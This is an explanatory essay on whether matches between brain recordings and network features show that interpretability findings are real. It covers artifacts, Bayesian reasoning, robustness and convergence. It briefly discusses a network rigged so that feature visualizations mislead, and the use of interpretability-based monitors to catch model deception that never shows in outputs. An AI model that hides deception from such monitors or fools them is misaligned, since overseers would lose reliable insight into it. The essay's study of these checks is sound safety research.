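# Convergence between brains and neural networks as evidence that interpretability findings are real

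## What interpretability claims, and what could make a claim false

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the intermediate steps the trained network computes, and they learn almost nothing about those steps by reading the weights one at a time. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those steps are. Its mechanistic branch describes the parts of trained networks in terms a person can follow, for example that one part responds to curves and another combines curves into circles.

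Critics ask whether interpretability's descriptions of a neural network reflect the network itself or only the method used to study it. Neuroscientists have the same worry about their own findings. Comparing networks with brains might settle the question. Some descriptions of artificial networks match what physiologists have found in animals, and a match between two such different systems seems to be evidence that the description is right. How strong that evidence is depends on what exactly the description claims.

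### Units, directions, features and circuits

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise: u(x) = max(0, w·x + b). This output is the unit's activation. Units form layers, each taking its input from earlier ones. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score for each class, such as "cat" or "feather".

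Suppose a unit receives a three-by-three patch of pixels, with weights of +1 on the left column, 0 on the middle and −1 on the right, and a constant of zero. On an evenly grey patch, the terms cancel and the activation is 0. If the left column is white (1) and the right is black (0), the activation is 3. If the colours are swapped, the sum is −3, so the unit outputs 0. Anyone can work out from the weights that the unit is an edge detector that responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the left.

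A feature is the property that the unit represents, here the edge, but the literature also uses the word for the unit itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some confusion to this double use and recommend the philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the unit) and its content (the edge). The distinction matters for comparisons with animals because a nerve cell and a line of computer memory can represent the same content even though they are different vehicles.

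A circuit is a set of features together with the weights the network uses to compute some of them from others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out much of this vocabulary, traced a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. A family of units in an early layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. Much of their input comes from cruder curve detectors one step earlier. When the weights between a crude detector and a full one of the same orientation are laid out by position, the positive weights form a curve. At each point along the full detector's preferred curve, crude detectors that match the local orientation excite it, and those that point the opposite way inhibit it. The essay borrows the word "motif" from biology for patterns that recur across circuits. More broadly, a motif is any feature, circuit or activity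 pattern described abstractly enough that it could occur in more than one system.

A single unit often doesn't correspond to a single feature. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such "polysemantic" units have led researchers to look at directions instead. The activations of a layer with n units are a list of n numbers, or a point h in an n-dimensional space. A direction φ is a weighted combination of units, and the product φ·h measures how strongly the current activity points in that direction. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network could store many more features than it has units, with some interference between them. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey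 of the field, describes this as still a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units to give every feature its own.

A single unit deserves special attention only in some parts of a network. In layers that apply the "zero if negative" rule to each unit separately, the axes of individual units are privileged, because rotating the space would change the computation. Language models also have a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream singles out one axis over another, so it would make little sense to compare one of its coordinates with one nerve cell.

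### Instruments for networks

Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit. For the output unit of the class "feather", this produces a picture full of feathers. Because every change is made to raise the activation, Olah and colleagues argue that the picture establishes a causal link between the pattern and the unit. The method can examine single units and directions, but only near their maximum activation and with images unlike any photograph.

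A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These dataset examples show what the unit responds to in ordinary input, and they may include a second, unrelated kind of stimulus. Weaker responses are also informative, since photographs that activate a curve detector moderately tend to show imperfect curves or curves slightly off its preferred angle. Physiologists also plot a tuning curve, which shows how the response changes with one property of the stimulus. Researchers can do the same for a network unit with computer-drawn curves at every angle.

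The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the first. It has a dictionary of m directions d₁ … dₘ, with m much larger than n, and approximates each activation vector as x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ, where nearly all the coefficients zⱼ are zero. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which a direction is active and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for a single layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B. How specific the directions are depends partly on the dictionary size the experimenter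 chooses, because a larger dictionary may split one direction for "bank" into separate directions for investment banks and river banks.

Unlike these methods, ablation tests what the rest of the network does with a unit's activity. The researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much worse the network performs. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component for a behaviour as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, so 1 means the behaviour has gone and 0 means nothing has changed. To test sufficiency, the researcher ablates everything else and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Redundancy complicates both tests, since another route through the network may do the same job. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

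### Instruments for brains

Electrodes pick up voltage changes close to nerve cells. *From Neurons to Cognition*, a review of recording methods in rodents, ranks them as the most direct measure of neuronal activity. They detect individual spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to signal, and time them to within about a millisecond. Matching spikes to cells requires a computation called spike sorting, which can assign two neurons' spikes to one cell. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* notes that electrodes are also more likely to detect large cells that fire often.

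In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons carrying a protein whose fluorescence changes with the cell's calcium level, which rises when the cell fires. The method can resolve many single cells, target one cell type, and follow the same cells over long periods, but it is slow. *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1*, a study of macaque visual cortex, notes that two-photon microscopes, the usual kind for this work, reach only the superficial layers. It also notes that the signal from the study's preferred indicator is proportional to firing only between 10 and 150 spikes per second. Outside that range, weak responses look too weak and strong ones too strong, so a cell may seem more selective than it would in an electrode recording. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations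 of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared imaging with electrode recording in the visual cortex of awake mice because neither gives complete and unbiased information about the cells.

Much of the data on human brains comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) because it requires no surgery. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which trail neural activity by several seconds, in blocks of tissue typically two or three millimetres across. Each block, or voxel, holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. An fMRI study can therefore show that a region carries information about faces, but not that any cell in it is a face detector.

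A researcher can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, repeat an input as often as necessary and undo any ablation. In a brain, the researcher can record only a sample of cells, and the instrument partly determines which ones. The quality of that sample limits how strong the evidence from an agreement between the network and the brain can be.

### Three senses of "real"

Someone who calls the curve detectors in InceptionV1 real may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each. Presence means that the pattern is in the network and that the method used to find it did not produce it. Use means that the network relies on the pattern to do its task. Recurrence means that other systems also have the pattern, without having copied it.

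A claim of presence is false if the finding is a method artifact, a pattern produced by the analysis or the stimuli rather than by what the system computes. In a well-known example from neuroscience, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to the plausible explanations that interpretability methods can give of networks with random weights. Artifacts arise partly because there are so many candidates to test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that among the thousands of candidate items in a dictionary, many will correlate with any given target by chance.

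A convincing picture is weak protection against this. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) wired six units together so that one responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization showed a donut. One of the six detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic visualization and switched the circuit between two paths. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They next tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, activations from visualizations resembled those from photographs of the same class about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. They also proved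 that knowing where a function peaks gives very little information about its values elsewhere, so for an arbitrary unit no reading of the optimized images can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint of its range. They advise using feature visualization to explore and not to confirm.

The test on the ordinary network covered only output units, and Olah and colleagues had given seven arguments for curve detectors rather than relying on pictures. The units respond to drawn curves near the expected angle and hardly at all to straight lines or corners. When a photograph of a curve rotates, one unit stops responding as its neighbour starts. Later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things containing curves. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using their understanding of the circuit, and obtained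 similar behaviour. Any of these checks could have failed, so they support the claim that the network contains curve detectors much more strongly than a picture would.

Sparse autoencoders rarely have this kind of support, and good reconstruction cannot replace it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. When all directions were equally frequent, three designs reproduced about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth found 99.9%. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, every design explained 71% of the variance, but the best found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones. Real activations may be structured differently, so these percentages may not carry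 over, but autoencoders trained on real activations can probably also reconstruct them well without finding their components.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that do reappear carry most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones together span much the same subspace each time. So the unstable features capture something real as a group, even though they don't individually. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Similarly, a biologist may describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no general theorem makes the recovered features unique or complete. If Williams and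 colleagues are right, disagreement between two autoencoders doesn't prove that either is wrong, though each would still have to predict what the network does.

An interpretability finding can identify a property that is present in a network but that the network does not use for its task. In many image classifiers, some units respond far more to one class of object than to the others, and this class selectivity is easy to measure. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that either discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Networks with much less selectivity classified test images almost as well as before, while networks with more did worse. In one comparison, accuracy was 6% higher with selectivity suppressed than with it strongly encouraged. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical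 review, adds that several common training techniques reduce selectivity without reducing performance.

The experiment refuted the claim that good performance requires selectivity. But changing the objective produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, and only ablating those units could show whether it does. Leavitt and Morcos had expected selectivity to help partly because it is so widespread in both brains and artificial networks, but in this case its recurrence was a poor guide to its usefulness.

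### The universality claim

The appeal to convergence goes back to universality, the last of three claims in *Zoom In*. The essay proposes that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) still lists the *Zoom In* claims as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

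The essay itself described the evidence in 2020 as anecdotal. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, small striped patches that work much like the edge detector above. Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four architectures. They had found some low-level features again in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They recognized that such evidence could mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs and still be different features. A proper demonstration would require finding the same features over several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights between them.

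The essay then turned to biology. Physiologists already believed that brains contain curve detectors. Finding a feature first in an artificial network and only later in an animal would be even better, "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested the fine-and-coarse texture units, or high-low frequency detectors, as a candidate. Such a discovery would bear directly on whether features recur. Using it to defend a disputed finding requires a further inference that the feature is really present in the artificial network, since a quirk of one visualization method in one network should not also appear in electrode recordings from an animal.

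The evidence since then is mixed. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that networks converge on similar algorithms or patterns of computation, from strong universality, the claim that the internal representations themselves converge. They find support for the weak form in features and circuits that recur across models. Support for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile.

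Whether these claims are true matters a good deal to people who check AI systems. Behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs, so they can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model lacks one. If the features inspectors find are present and in use, inspecting the internals might fill that gap, for instance by exposing deception that never shows in the output. A monitor built on an artifact would give false confidence. Universality also affects how much work inspectors can carry over from one model to the next. Olah and colleagues imagine that, if it holds in its strongest sense, a "periodic table of visual features" could serve for every vision model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these "stop changing every year".

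## When agreement between two systems counts as evidence

Suppose researchers describe a feature in an artificial network, and physiologists then find cells in an animal that respond in the same way. The match supports the researchers' description only if it would have been less likely had the description been wrong. Bayes's theorem makes this exact. Let R be the hypothesis that the feature is real, A the hypothesis that it is a method artifact, and M the match. Then

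P(R | M) / P(A | M) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(M | R) / P(M | A)]

Here, a feature is "real" if it is present in the network. After a match, the odds that the feature is real equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the feature is real divided by the probability of a match if it is an artifact. Claims that the network uses the feature, or that the feature recurs elsewhere, have different alternatives, so each needs its own likelihood ratio.

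### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a feature found in a network is equally likely to be real or an artifact before anyone looks for it in an animal's brain. Suppose also that a real feature has a 0.4 probability of being found there, well below 1 because the brain may solve the problem differently and electrodes may miss the relevant cells, while an artifact has a 0.02 probability of matching by chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.02 = 20, so a match raises the probability that the feature is real from 50% to about 95%.

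If the researchers analysed both systems with the same method, and that method tends to produce the pattern from almost any data, the probability of a match when the finding is an artifact might be 0.3 instead of 0.02. The ratio would then fall to 1.3 and confidence after a match to about 57%, although the two tuning curves may look just as similar.

Failing to find a match is also evidence that the feature is an artifact. With the original numbers, the probability of finding no match is 0.6 if the feature is real and 0.98 if it is an artifact, so confidence that it is real drops to about 38%. The drop is modest because real features would often fail to match too.

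Searching through many candidates makes a lucky match likely. If researchers compare 100 candidate features with the animal and each has a 2% chance of matching by luck, the probability of at least one lucky match is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. How much to trust a particular match depends on how many of the candidates are real. If half are real, and each real one has a 40% chance of matching, the researchers should expect about 20 true matches and one false one. If only one is real, they should expect 0.4 true matches and two false ones, so any given match has about a 17% chance of being true. At the same 2% rate, a sparse autoencoder dictionary with 73,728 items would yield almost 1,500 lucky matches.

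Researchers can also search for a match among the animal's cells. An artifact compared with 20 cell types has about a one in three chance of matching at least one. Predicting the match beforehand avoids this problem because it fixes both the feature and its counterpart. This justifies the special weight Olah and colleagues gave to features found in a network before they were found in an animal.

### Robustness in the philosophy of science

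Philosophers call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. Much of their discussion goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations that nobody could solve, so biologists use simple models they know to be false. Levins proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications, or as Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, Levins used three models to derive the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third included explicit genetics.

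The same paper describes a case in which agreement between two models was misleading. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. The equation implies that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population, and a quite different model of predators and prey gave the same result. Levins traced the agreement to an unintended property of both models, which is that a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding a simple term for outside predation can reverse the result.

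Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explained why independent methods are valuable. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p₀, the probability that all of them fail is p₀ᵐ. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But if they share a fault, they can all fail together as often as one time in ten, no matter how many methods there are. Wimsatt called the result of wrongly assuming independence "illusory robustness".

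In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober attacked the idea that agreement between models counts as evidence, saying it "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). They objected that models built around a common assumption cannot be independent. They also argued that if one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if they are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that models are usually partly true. Call the common core C and the varying simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result in combination with each V, and the Vs cover all the admissible alternatives, then C implies the result on its own. If they cover only some of the alternatives, confidence should grow with their range.

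A brain and a network differ in their material, how they learn and the instruments used to record them, but they may share more than the researchers had in mind. If researchers want to attribute a match to the shared task of recognising objects, but both systems also learned from similar scenes, the researchers cannot use the match to separate the effect of the task from that of the scenes.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argued that independence was the wrong requirement. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Pollen from other species moved too, so the cause was not the unusual shape of the first species' pollen. Powdered minerals also moved, so it was not a vital force in organic matter either. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their set-up and a fault in one would probably have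 affected the others. They were still good evidence because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. In Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful diversity if the favoured hypothesis predicts that it will give the same result and a surviving rival predicts that it will not.

The gain from eliminating a rival depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it had fitted the earlier evidence. In another invented example, the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 50%, a rival 30% and all other explanations together 20%. If a new result eliminates the rival, and the other explanations predict that result as well as the favoured hypothesis does, the favoured hypothesis rises to 50/70, or 71%. If the rival had started at 3% and the favoured hypothesis still at 50%, it would have risen only to 52%.

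On this account, the many differences between a mouse and an image classifier don't strengthen the evidence if the main rival explanation is an artifact of the analysis and researchers analysed both systems with the same software. Analysing the same network again with an unrelated method might provide stronger evidence. Biologists exposed an artifact this way with the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure in early electron micrographs of bacteria. Schupbach cites it as a failure of robustness because whether it appeared depended on how they prepared the sample.

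Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is among models. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that agreement among model results can confirm an empirical claim only if those results have the right indirect links to evidence. A hundred trained networks with the same feature count as a hundred observations for a claim about networks, but only as models for a claim about brains, which still requires recordings from a brain.

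### Convergent evolution

Biologists face a similar problem when two species have the same trait. The species may have inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or evolved it separately (convergence). Only convergence suggests that the trait is a good solution that tends to evolve again. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor, more than 500 million years ago, had at most simple light-sensitive organs. Their retinas also face opposite ways. But both lineages inherited light-sensitive proteins and a gene, Pax6, that helps start the development of the eye. The overall design is convergent and some of the parts are homologous, so whether the similarity counts as convergence depends on the level of description.

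Similar cases occur in the nervous system. Jan, in *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges or bars at a particular angle. Pigeons, turtles and macaques descend from an ancestor that already had eyes and a visual system, so the four cases are not all independent. The layout of these neurons varies more. Only some animals have neurons with different preferred angles arranged around a point like the vanes of a pinwheel. Jan concludes that broad principles may be universal while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and ecology.

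Researchers who compare brains with networks have to choose how abstractly to describe a motif. A loose description such as "responds to edges" will match many systems, some of them by chance. A description that includes the tuning curve, the inputs and the signs of the connections will match fewer systems, but a match will be far harder to attribute to chance.

Artificial networks share no ancestors with animals, but engineers modelled convolutional networks, the standard kind of image classifier for much of the 2010s, partly on the visual cortex. A resemblance that comes from that design is closer to inheritance than to convergence.

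### Where a shared cause can lie

A shared cause is anything the two systems, or the two studies, have in common that would produce a match whether or not the described computation is real. Different shared causes can undermine different claims.

| Location | How it produces a match | What it puts in doubt | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis method | The same procedure draws the same pattern from unrelated data | Presence, in both systems | Different methods give the same match |
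| Test stimuli | Two properties always occur together, so detectors for different things respond alike | Presence of the feature as described | The match survives on stimuli that separate the properties |
| Training data | Both systems learned from similar scenes or sounds | Recurrence in systems with other experience, and the claim that the task requires the feature | A network trained on very different data develops the feature too |
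| Designer's choices | Engineers build in a structure or training target that yields the pattern | Recurrence without copying, and use if the pattern is a by-product | The pattern survives when engineers vary the choice |
| Copying of human output | The network learns from text, labels or captions that people produced | Recurrence without copying | A network trained without human output develops the feature too |

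A feature can be an artifact in the strict sense only if the analysis method or the test stimuli produced it. If a network and a monkey both have curve detectors because both learned from scenes full of curves, the detectors are real in both, and the match is still good evidence that they are present. It is much weaker evidence that recognising objects requires curve detectors, because the match would be almost as likely if such scenes tended to produce them whatever the task. The same match can have a likelihood ratio of 20 for the claim that the detectors are present and close to 1 for the claim that object recognition requires them.

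Designers' choices are central to the dispute over networks that develop grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Copying matters most for language models. A model trained on what people write about sadness may well have and use a feature that corresponds to something in human brains, but it did not arrive at that feature independently.

Matching responses are weak evidence that either system uses the matched feature, as with class-selective units. To support that claim, researchers would also have to show that ablation has matching effects in both systems.

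### Why separate systems might arrive at the same feature

The probability of a match if the feature is real, 0.4 in the example, depends on how strongly systems tend to converge. Olah, *Zoom In*'s lead author, discussed this convergence in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared the way features recur across networks to the similar anatomies of animals. He found it most remarkable that the connections between features recur too, which made it tempting to conclude that these are basic building blocks of vision that might also form in humans.

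Olah's other example was a set of units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to pair images with captions. One unit responds to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow", and to words such as "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had found comparable cells in people, including one that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. The resemblance is striking, but people wrote the captions, and training CLIP to match pictures of lemons with the word "lemon" directly rewards linking the two. Copying of human output is therefore a serious alternative explanation for these units, though not for curve detectors.

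Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle as a general reason to expect convergence. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and so the more alike any two successful networks are likely to be. Their argument was informal, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map T plus a constant a turns the activity of one into that of the other, so that z_B(x) = T·z_A(x) + a for every input x. Strong alignment requires each unit in one layer to correspond to a single unit in the other, up to rescaling. A layer with one curve detector and a layer that spreads the same information over ten units could be weakly but not strongly aligned.

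Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. Under the "zero if negative" rule, a unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or rotate a layer's activity, but it cannot remove a kink. If two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, with this rule in between, their kinks must fall in the same places, so their units must correspond. This holds only for units that the task uses, meaning that their input crosses zero and their output affects the next layer. If the task needs at least m such units in a layer of d units, at least m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if it needs at least 80 in a layer of 100, at least 80% must match.

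A second theorem shows that if two networks contain no redundant units and are weakly aligned in their last layer, their earlier layers are almost always strongly aligned too. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for hard tasks.

The conclusion depends on conditions that nobody has verified. Trained networks may contain many redundant units, and training might steer them towards the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect training to do this, and they take the benefits of larger models as evidence that much of the capacity is in use, but they leave both matters to future work. A brain would also have to resemble their layered networks closely enough for the theorems to apply. Systems with similar computations also need not have similar weights,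 although Olah's remark about connections might suggest otherwise. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across training runs but their weights more different.

If the contravariance principle holds for brains, it matters most when a comparison finds no match. Suppose it raises the probability of a match for a real feature from 0.4 to 0.9 and leaves the probability for an artifact at 0.02. Confidence that a feature is real then rises only from 95% to 98% when there is a match, but drops from 38% to about 9% when there isn't. Anyone who uses contravariance to defend interpretability findings should therefore treat a missing counterpart as strong evidence against a finding.

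Contravariance predicts agreement between systems that solve the same task. Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis instead attributes agreement to the structure of the world. Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away, so a fairly short summary is enough to predict the system's effects there. For a chair, the summary would include its position and shape but not the motions of its molecules. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learning system, even those with different tasks, will settle on roughly the same summaries, including many of the concepts people use. The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis rests on evidence of such agreement in the partial alignment between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Yamins and Nayebi note that this alignment is much lower than contravariance predicts for two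 solutions to one task.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, also trace convergence to a common constraint. A system with limited resources has to compress its experience to predict. A shortcut that works in only one setting, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, needs more and more exceptions as settings change, but a description that holds in every setting does not. They argue that evolution and gradient descent are so different that a common result points to a common constraint. But different learning processes can still share data, and Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge a strong rival explanation in natural image statistics, similar tasks and built-in architecture. They propose holding the data and architecture fixed, varying the range of changes a network experiences, and measuring its similarity to the brain. If the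 rival explanation is right, accuracy on ordinary test images should account for most of the similarity. Networks whose experience varies in the way an animal's does should be more brain-like at the same accuracy if Dittrich and Kinne are right.

### Claims that reach beyond the network

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more cautious about what a network can reveal. They hold that every inference depends on how researchers measured the system, and they recommend looking for what stays constant across training runs, tasks and implementations. Even a mechanism that stays constant is only a hypothesis about anything outside the model, because a network may predict its data through a different process from the one that produced them. Confirming the hypothesis requires independent evidence, such as behavioural experiments, new datasets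 or interventions.

Recordings from an animal's brain can support a claim about a neural network as well as one about the brain, but a match between the two cannot fully support both claims. If researchers accept a doubtful network feature because it resembles a doubtful pattern in the brain, and then accept the brain pattern because the network has it too, they have counted the same evidence twice. At least one of the two findings needs independent support.

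Hu and colleagues also warn that a component can affect behaviour without having the role researchers assign to it. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along. Artificial networks present a similar complication. When researchers ablate an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components partly compensate. Two systems could therefore react alike to an ablation for different reasons. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance what operation a component performs, which later quantities an intervention should change, and which it should leave unchanged.

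## Single visual features found in both networks and animals

Researchers who already know a feature from animals know what to look for in a network and may accept a familiar description too easily, so a feature that nobody expected is a stronger test. Physiologists knew of cells that respond to curves, and of human cells that respond to one particular person, before anyone found similar units in networks. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in a network first, then a possible counterpart in mice in 2026.

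### Curve detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the same series as *Zoom In*, calls curve detectors a natural feature for a vision system to have. We can easily imagine how a network could build them from edge detectors and what it would use them for. Researchers tested the detectors with drawn curves, modelling these experiments on earlier ones with curve-detecting cells in animals.

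The evidence that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors doesn't depend on animals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an interpretable artificial network. If such evidence had already raised confidence in the detectors to 95%, a match with animals that had a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it only to 99.7%. The match matters more for the claim that curve detectors recur in other systems.

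Single units may not account for every feature, even in this well-studied case. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they examined one unit at a time. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable also contributed to interpretable features.

Curve detectors in many networks also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, and nobody is sure why. A team applied a method much like feature visualization to a cell in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, and found that one of the cell's strongest stimuli was a circle with lines sticking out of it. A single cell is weak evidence, but this match is hard to attribute to researchers' expectations, because the general idea of a curve detector would not have led anyone to predict those lines.

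### High-low frequency detectors in image networks

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness alternates across an image. Woven cloth seen close up has a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus wall has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1. These units respond when one side of their patch of the image has a high spatial frequency and the other side has a low one. The researchers had not expected to find such units.

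They first made feature visualizations with an added term that rewards variety, to get images for each unit that differed from one another as much as possible. All of the images still showed a contrast between fine and coarse texture. Many of the photographs that activated the units most showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird or the lattice of a microphone. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The article distinguishes these units from boundary detectors because they also respond to some changes of frequency where no object ends.

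To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the patterns and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units covered the full circle.

The weights show how the network builds these units. Let W(c, p) be the weight that a detector gives to unit c of an earlier layer at position p. The researchers approximated these weights by a sum of two products:

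W(c, p) ≈ h(c)·a(p) + l(c)·b(p)

The numbers h(c) and l(c) cannot be negative, and they measure how strongly each earlier unit belongs to each of two groups. The numbers a(p) and b(p) describe where in the patch each group excites or inhibits the detector. The same two groups appeared for every detector. Tests with drawn textures showed that one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two spatial patterns were nearly opposite, so b(p) ≈ −a(p). If H(p) and L(p) are the weighted activities of the two groups at position p, the detector's input is therefore roughly

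Σₚ a(p)·[H(p) − L(p)]

If a(p) is positive on the left and negative on the right, the detector responds when the left side has the finer texture. When the same texture covers both sides, the two halves largely cancel.

A factorization like this can make weights look tidier than they are. InceptionV1 also passes the signal between the two layers through a small number of channels, and this bottleneck already gives the weights a similar structure. But the researchers found much the same two groups in other networks without the bottleneck, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

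The next layer seems to use the detectors mainly to help find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units there with the strongest overall weights from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. These units combine changes of frequency with ordinary edges and colour contrast, and they tend to ignore which side has the higher frequency. Some of their weights are inhibitory and mark places where an object should continue without a break. The weights show how the network could use the feature, but only ablating the 15 detectors would show how much boundary detection depends on them.

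Three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, contain similar families of units between 29% and 33% of the way through their layers. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects contained candidates for three orientations. These results are good evidence that the feature recurs among convolutional networks trained on photographs.

### Bipartite neurons in the mouse

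In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response intact. The complex cell, the classic example, responds to stripes at a particular angle wherever the light and dark bars fall. Earlier studies had mostly tested changes that the experimenters thought of in advance, because nobody can show an animal every possible image.

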